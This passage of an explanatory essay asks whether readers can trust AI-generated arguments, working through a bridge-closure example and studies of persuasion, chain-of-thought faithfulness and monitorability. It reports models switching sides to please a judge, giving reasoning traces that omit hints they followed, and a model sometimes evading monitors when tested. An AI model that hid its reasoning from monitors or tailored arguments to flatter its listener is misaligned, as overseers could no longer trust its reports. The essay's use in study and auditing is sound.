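Another reply points out that publishing a ghostwriter's work as one's own raises nearly the same problem, whatever models are like inside. That supports the rule against passing off a model's text as one's own, but it makes the claims about models' minds less important. Some commenters also argue that models can investigate, since current ones look things up, run code and correct themselves. TsviBT answers that the post means investigation that produces interesting new concepts. But the official needs investigation like searching a repair log, which a model can do without new concepts.

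The point about follow-up questions is more useful to her. An engineer who has thought about the bridge for a month could say which objections he considered and why he rejected them. A model can list objections and replies when asked, but the list doesn't show that it considered those objections when it wrote the argument. She can still check whether each reply is right.

### How persuasive are models?

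The invented figures rest on the assumption that a model can make a convincing case for almost anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the persuasiveness of current models with that of skilled people. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a policy for the UK from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

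The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

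The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, but this is a correlation, and groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways.

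Accuracy seemed to matter much less. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

Another study tested whether AI could also get people to act. Professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model by 21.3 pence.

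In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not extend to people who already know and trust each other. The policies also had no agreed right answer, so the study doesn't show how much more easily a model can defend a truth than a falsehood. But if readers respond about equally to accurate and inaccurate claims, a model may succeed almost as well with falsehoods as with truths, at least when readers don't check. The official can read the argument slowly and look up each premise, which is hard to do in a chat where 294 words arrive at once.

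### Does it help to know which side the model prefers?

The debate study by Carro and colleagues suggests that finding out whether a model was arguing for its own view would do little to correct for selection. As described earlier, models were more persuasive on the side that matched their previous answers, but their arguments for the other side got better ratings. They were also more persuasive on the matching side when a single model advised the judge without an opponent. The better-rated arguments tended to include more evidence and examples. The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to give more elaborate accounts, though they doubt how far this applies to machines.

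An official who knew that the model preferred to keep the bridge open would therefore not know whether to give its argument for closing the bridge more weight or less. If she can check the argument, she doesn't need to do either.

The same study found that models may choose a side to suit the judge even when nobody tells them which side to take. Before some debates, the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's earlier answer, then let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge was likely to favour, which they rarely did without the description. So if a resident mentions that he is tired of detours, a chatbot may argue for keeping the bridge open because of that remark. A chatbot answering an ordinary question may do this less often, because the models in the study were trying to win over a judge.

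### Asking for the case on each side

An obvious remedy is to ask for the best case for closing the bridge and the best case for keeping it open. Courts rely on a similar idea. Either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any piece of evidence, so the court should hear it all. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possibilities, but he points out that real questions often have more.

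The earlier figures show what the official gains. Suppose a model produces a convincing case with probability 0.9 for the right side and 0.8 for the wrong side, and that its success on one side is independent of its success on the other. If only the case for closing convinces her, the probability that closing is right is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

This is a clear improvement on 0.53, but 72% of the time both cases will convince her, leaving her back at even odds. The remedy is therefore more useful for finding claims to check than for deciding by which case sounds better. If a crew has welded the girders, that supports the case for the open bridge, so a model arguing that case may include it, and the official can then call the crew.

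She should also have the two cases written in separate conversations, so that the model can't see one while writing the other. When Carro and colleagues let the second debater see the first one's argument before replying, the judge, which was also a model, strongly favoured the second debater in five of six pairings. People may not share this bias. She also shouldn't assume that two equally polished cases are equally strong, since a model that is good at arguing both sides can make a weak case look as substantial as a strong one.

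In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) develop the remedy for questions with more than two answers. *Evaluative AI* is a proposal for systems that present several hypotheses, with evidence for and against each. Most systems instead make one recommendation and then explain it. Yin and colleagues cite studies in which a single recommendation led users to rely on it too much or dismiss it without enough thought. In their medical example, fever, cough and a positive test support or count against possible diagnoses, which in turn support or count against three treatments. When all the evidence has equal weight, two treatments tie at 0.40 and the third scores 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add evidence.

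For the bridge, such a system might compare closing it completely, closing it only to lorries, and keeping it open with weekly inspections. The official might never have thought of closing it only to lorries if she had asked only for the cases for and against closing it. But somebody still has to supply the weights, as in the system by Freedman and colleagues. Yin and colleagues also say it is unclear whether existing methods keep the ranking stable when the weights change slightly. Their position paper doesn't test whether people make better decisions with such a system.

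A model can't supply a fact it doesn't have, no matter which sides it is asked to argue. Opposing sides in court have separate investigators, but a model usually draws on the same information for every side. If it can't access the repair log, it will leave the welding out of both the case for closing the bridge and the case for keeping it open.

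## Does it matter whether the argument is the model's real reason?

Suppose the model does have the repair log. Its case for closing the bridge takes account of the log, the inspection report and the code, and the official has checked every step. But she began by telling the model that she wanted the bridge closed, and she now suspects it would have agreed with her whatever the documents contained. The argument is good, but it may have played no part in how the model reached its answer.

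### When is a reason the real one?

For people, this is a question about the basing relation, which connects a belief to the reasons it is held for. Miss Knowit and Miss Not both believe that Mr Mansour is guilty, but only Miss Knowit bases her belief on the trial evidence. An obvious test is to imagine taking that evidence away. Miss Knowit would change her mind, while Miss Not would still think he was guilty because he looked suspicious.

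This test can miss a real reason or count something that isn't one. A juror might have two reasons, each sufficient by itself, such as the fingerprints and a confession. If the court excluded the fingerprints, she would still think Mansour guilty, so the test would miss one of her reasons. In another case, hearing the eyewitnesses might make a nervous juror stare at Mansour, notice his scowl and convict him for that. She would not have believed he was guilty without the eyewitnesses, so the test would wrongly count their evidence as her reason. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, a standard problem for the view that basing is simply causation.

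The counterpart for a model is faithfulness, or how closely its stated reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. Deviant causes are possible here too, because writing a reasoning trace gives a model more computation before it answers, which might help whatever the trace contains. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) favours a more natural explanation over this one, that the model uses the facts and intermediate results it has written down.

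An argument can be good without being faithful, and faithful without being good:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Good argument** | The model finds the cracks in the report and the rule in the code, and recommends closing the bridge because of them. | The model recommends closing the bridge because the official said she wanted that, then cites the cracks and the code. |
| **Bad argument** | The model recommends keeping the bridge open because it has had no accident in sixty years. That record did produce the answer, but it doesn't deal with the cracks. | The model recommends keeping the bridge open because a resident complained about detours, then cites the sixty-year record. |

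The official can check the text to see whether an argument is good, but not whether it is faithful. Researchers can even produce good, unfaithful arguments deliberately. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), researchers gave models the correct answer to a problem and asked for clear, convincing steps leading to it. Such steps may be flawless even though they played no part in choosing the answer.

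### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to add a cue to the question that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 and found that models changed their answers because of the cues, then justified the new answers without mentioning the cues.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write a trace before they answer, by giving them hints. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than models without reasoning training. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

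In another part of *Two Regimes*, researchers added a note in which the user tentatively suggested the correct answer. They kept cases in which the model was wrong without the note, was right with it, and never mentioned the note. They rejected only three cases because the model openly deferred to the user. In the remaining traces, the model appears to work out the right answer by itself.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some would have changed without any hint. Suppose 100 answers switch to the suggested option, and 10 of them would have switched anyway. If the model mentions the hint in 18 of the other 90, the disclosure rate is 20%. Dividing by all 100 would give 18%. A careful test therefore needs repeated runs without the hint.

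The disclosure rate also depends on the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a model receives a cue about someone's preferences. A model that discloses following the official's remark might therefore not disclose following an instruction from the company that runs the chatbot. A trace that omits a hint can still describe other steps that influenced the answer, so this test can't show that no part of the trace influenced it.

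### Changing the trace

Another approach is to interfere with the trace itself. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 in several ways, which would look like this for the bridge:

- **Early answering.** Cut the trace after its first sentence and ask for the recommendation. If it is always the same as before, the later sentences probably weren't needed.
- **Injected mistakes.** Change "cracks of 31 centimetres" to "cracks of 3 centimetres" and let the model continue. If it still recommends closure under a rule that applies only above 10, the measurement in the trace wasn't controlling the answer.
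- **Paraphrase.** Reword the trace without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, it depended on something other than the stated reasons.
- **Filler.** Replace the trace with meaningless tokens. If the model does equally well, the extra computation may have helped more than the content.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) sums up the work of Turpin, Lanham and their colleagues as showing that explanations often, but not always, act as rationalizations after the fact. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, which injects errors into reasoning traces, concludes that a trace's causal role depends on the difficulty of the task. This makes sense, because a model that can answer an easy question immediately doesn't need the steps it writes down.

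These tests are harder to interpret when the evidence is also in the prompt. If a researcher deletes the sentence about cracks from the trace, the model can still read about them in the inspection report. An unchanged recommendation would show that the model didn't need that sentence, but the cracks may still have influenced it. To test whether they did, the researcher has to change the report as well.

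An injected mistake can also make a good model look unfaithful. If the model uses 31 centimetres because the injected 3 contradicts the report, but doesn't write down the correction, its answer no longer follows from the altered trace. The model has responded correctly to the evidence but failed to explain its answer.

### Looking inside the computation

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the model's activations instead of its words. In a method called *activation patching*, they save the activations from one run and copy some of them into another. For example, they could run the model on a report of long cracks and then on a report of short ones, and copy the activations that seem to represent crack length from the first run into the second. If the second run's recommendation changes from "keep it open" to "close it", those activations influence the answer.

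*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions that are each designed to produce a particular new answer. Many earlier studies measured only how far performance fell. Getting the predicted answer is better evidence, because almost any damage to a model can make it perform worse, but random damage is unlikely to produce that answer repeatedly. The paper also runs a standard test on the text of the same items to measure how far the two methods disagree.

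Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to follow a model's computation as it happens. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Their method, VERITAS, describes in words what happens at each layer for every token of the reasoning trace. It does this using derivatives, which measure how small changes in one quantity affect another. A classifier then looks for patterns that indicate unfaithful reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that the method generalises to different datasets and model designs. Its descriptions are still interpretations of the computation, and the classifier's accuracy is limited by the quality of the labels it learns from.

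Internal evidence can reveal influences that the trace leaves out. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* describes research in which probes, applied after a model had written its trace, were better at predicting whether it had used a hint than a language model that read the whole trace. But a probe only reads the activations, so researchers still need an intervention to show what the model uses.

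### Are traces becoming less useful?

Developers read traces partly to catch misconduct, such as a model planning to exceed its instructions. A model's *monitorability* is how useful its output is for this purpose. A trace that doesn't fully describe the computation can still be useful, since a monitor may need only one revealing sentence.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card describes the overall decrease as "substantial".

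These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that the model evades them in ordinary use. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. But if those flags depended partly on reading traces, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour that the monitors missed. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading traces.

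Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that can run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

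### The facsimile problem

Even a model that hides nothing may produce good arguments by a process quite unlike the reasoning in those arguments. Haas and colleagues, writing about moral questions in *Nature* in 2026, call this the *facsimile problem*. Freire, Nahon and colleagues explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that an assessor struggles to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training text.

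The problem matters because we normally treat what someone does (*performance*) as evidence of their underlying ability (*competence*). An engineer who explains correctly why one cracked bridge should close can probably assess another. A model that has seen hundreds of essays about cracked bridges might produce a similar one without being able to assess an unusual case. Freire and colleagues suggest that fluent language makes readers perceive a mind behind it, much as people see faces in clouds.

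Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the *Nature* paper, suggested in UAB Reporter (2026) that researchers write problems models haven't seen and vary both the details that matter morally and those that don't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine to keep a surprise party secret, while the day of the week makes no difference. He also suggested changing the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a brief open-ended response instead of a multiple-choice one.

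An assessor could vary the length of the bridge's cracks, the code's limit and the date of the last repair, and separately vary the bridge's name and the day of the week. A competent system should respond to the changes that matter and ignore the others. If it did this reliably across unfamiliar cases, its answers would be hard to dismiss as copies, even if it had learned its method from patterns in text, since people also learn to reason partly from examples.

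But success wouldn't show that the model's explanations were faithful. The model might respond correctly to the length of the cracks but cite the cost of repairs as its reason for every closure. Responding to good reasons and reporting them accurately are different abilities, so an assessor has to test both.

### When an agent acts against its own assessment

A system's actions may also be guided by something other than its judgment about its evidence. Agolli calls an agent *epistemically akratic* if it believes a claim while also believing that its present evidence doesn't justify that claim. The agent that accepted a warning about its work on a security flaw but kept its conclusion was in this position.

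Requiring such an agent to give up any conclusion it judges unjustified can make the agent worse. Agolli calls this rule the *veto* and illustrates the problem with an invented example. An evaluator has criticised 1,000 of the agent's conclusions, of which 100 came from sound reasoning and 900 did not. The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each unsound conclusion it keeps. It scores 0 if it drops them all and −800 if it keeps them all.

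Now suppose that an internal signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, for a score of 50. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning can't use this signal, but its own check classifies 920 of the 1,000 cases correctly. It rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, including 57 sound ones. The veto would discard all 101 and reduce the score to 37.

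An assessment can therefore be right 92% of the time and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent. Agolli doesn't recommend ignoring the assessment, though. Of the kept conclusions, 44 of the 101 it rejects are unsound, compared with one of the 39 it approves, so its rejections are a good guide to what needs checking.

Some evidence supports parts of this example, but no one has shown that a current system has all of them together. Agolli cites a study by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe distinguished a model's correct answers from its errors with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answers were true scored 0.74. But a correct answer can come from bad reasoning, and Agolli says that no study has yet measured a signal that tracks whether the reasoning was sound.

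To find out, Agolli proposes looking for a *double dissociation*, a pattern that neuropsychologists use as evidence that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Researchers would intervene in two ways:

1. Keep the evaluator's warning and track record the same, and strengthen or weaken the agent's internal signal. This should change whether the agent keeps its conclusion, but not its assessment of that conclusion.
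2. Keep the signal strong, and change the evaluator's track record. This should change the agent's assessment, but not whether it keeps its conclusion.

This is much better evidence than two contradictory sentences, which a model might write just because it got two different prompts. It would show what each state depends on, which is close to what we want to know when we ask about basing. Whether both states count as beliefs would still depend on the criteria for belief. Agolli thinks the warning about the veto holds even if the states are only the outputs of two processes.

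### Which decisions depend on the real reason?

The official needs only the argument and her own checks to accept that this bridge should close. The cracks and the code support closure even if the model recommended it because of her opening remark. A model trying to agree with her may leave things out, just as a model told to argue for closure may, but she has already checked the repair log.

The model's real reason does matter for predicting its next answer. Suppose another bridge has the same cracks, and a colleague asks about it without saying what he wants. The model will probably recommend closure again if the cracks produced its first recommendation, but it may not if the official's remark did. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking, and other research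 that found gaps between models' abstract principles and their judgments about particular cases. So the reasons a model gives one person may not reliably predict what it will tell another.

An auditor looking for hidden motives also has to examine more than the argument. Suppose a company that sells girders has instructed its chatbot to favour replacement over repair. Even if every reason in the chatbot's advice were true and relevant, the town would still want to know about the instruction. "Motive" here can mean whatever systematically pushes the answers in one direction, so the auditor doesn't need to show that the chatbot wants anything.

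The official also needs more than one good argument before she judges the model competent and lets it decide which of the town's bridges to inspect. She needs to know that it responds to the right features in cases she won't check herself. A record of its decisions on varied cases would be better evidence of this than its explanations. If the model were akratic in Agolli's sense, its explanations could be especially misleading, because it might write that the evidence didn't justify closing a bridge while continuing to plan the closure.

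### Don't people rationalize too?

People also give reasons that didn't produce their decisions. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that the position had influenced them. The position acted much like a planted hint. Agolli also notes a human precedent for his divided agent in research that separates the unconscious control of thought from people's explicit judgments about their own thinking.

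The comparison is a good reply to anyone who rejects a model's argument only because it is a rationalization. We don't dismiss the evidence against Mr Mansour just because Miss Not recites it. A stricter rule for a model's text would be unfair when we can inspect its premises and inference equally well.

Pointing out that people often rationalize is a poor reply when the real reason matters. If an employer rejects an applicant and cites her lack of experience, an investigator may compare her with less experienced applicants he hired. The investigator doesn't take the employer's word for it because people often rationalize. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't take a model's word for why it favours replacing girders.

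A model also differs from a human official in two ways. A person who has defended a decision in public may feel bound by the reasons she gave, so even an invented reason can guide what she does next. A model starting a new conversation usually has no record of what it told somebody else. An official who rationalizes a prejudice affects her own town, whereas a single model may give advice with the same hidden influence to hundreds of towns.

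A model's reasons are easier to test than a person's. The official can open a new conversation, give the model the same documents and leave out her remark about wanting the bridge closed. She can do this twenty times and count how often the recommendation changes. She can't do the same with her deputy, who will remember her remark.
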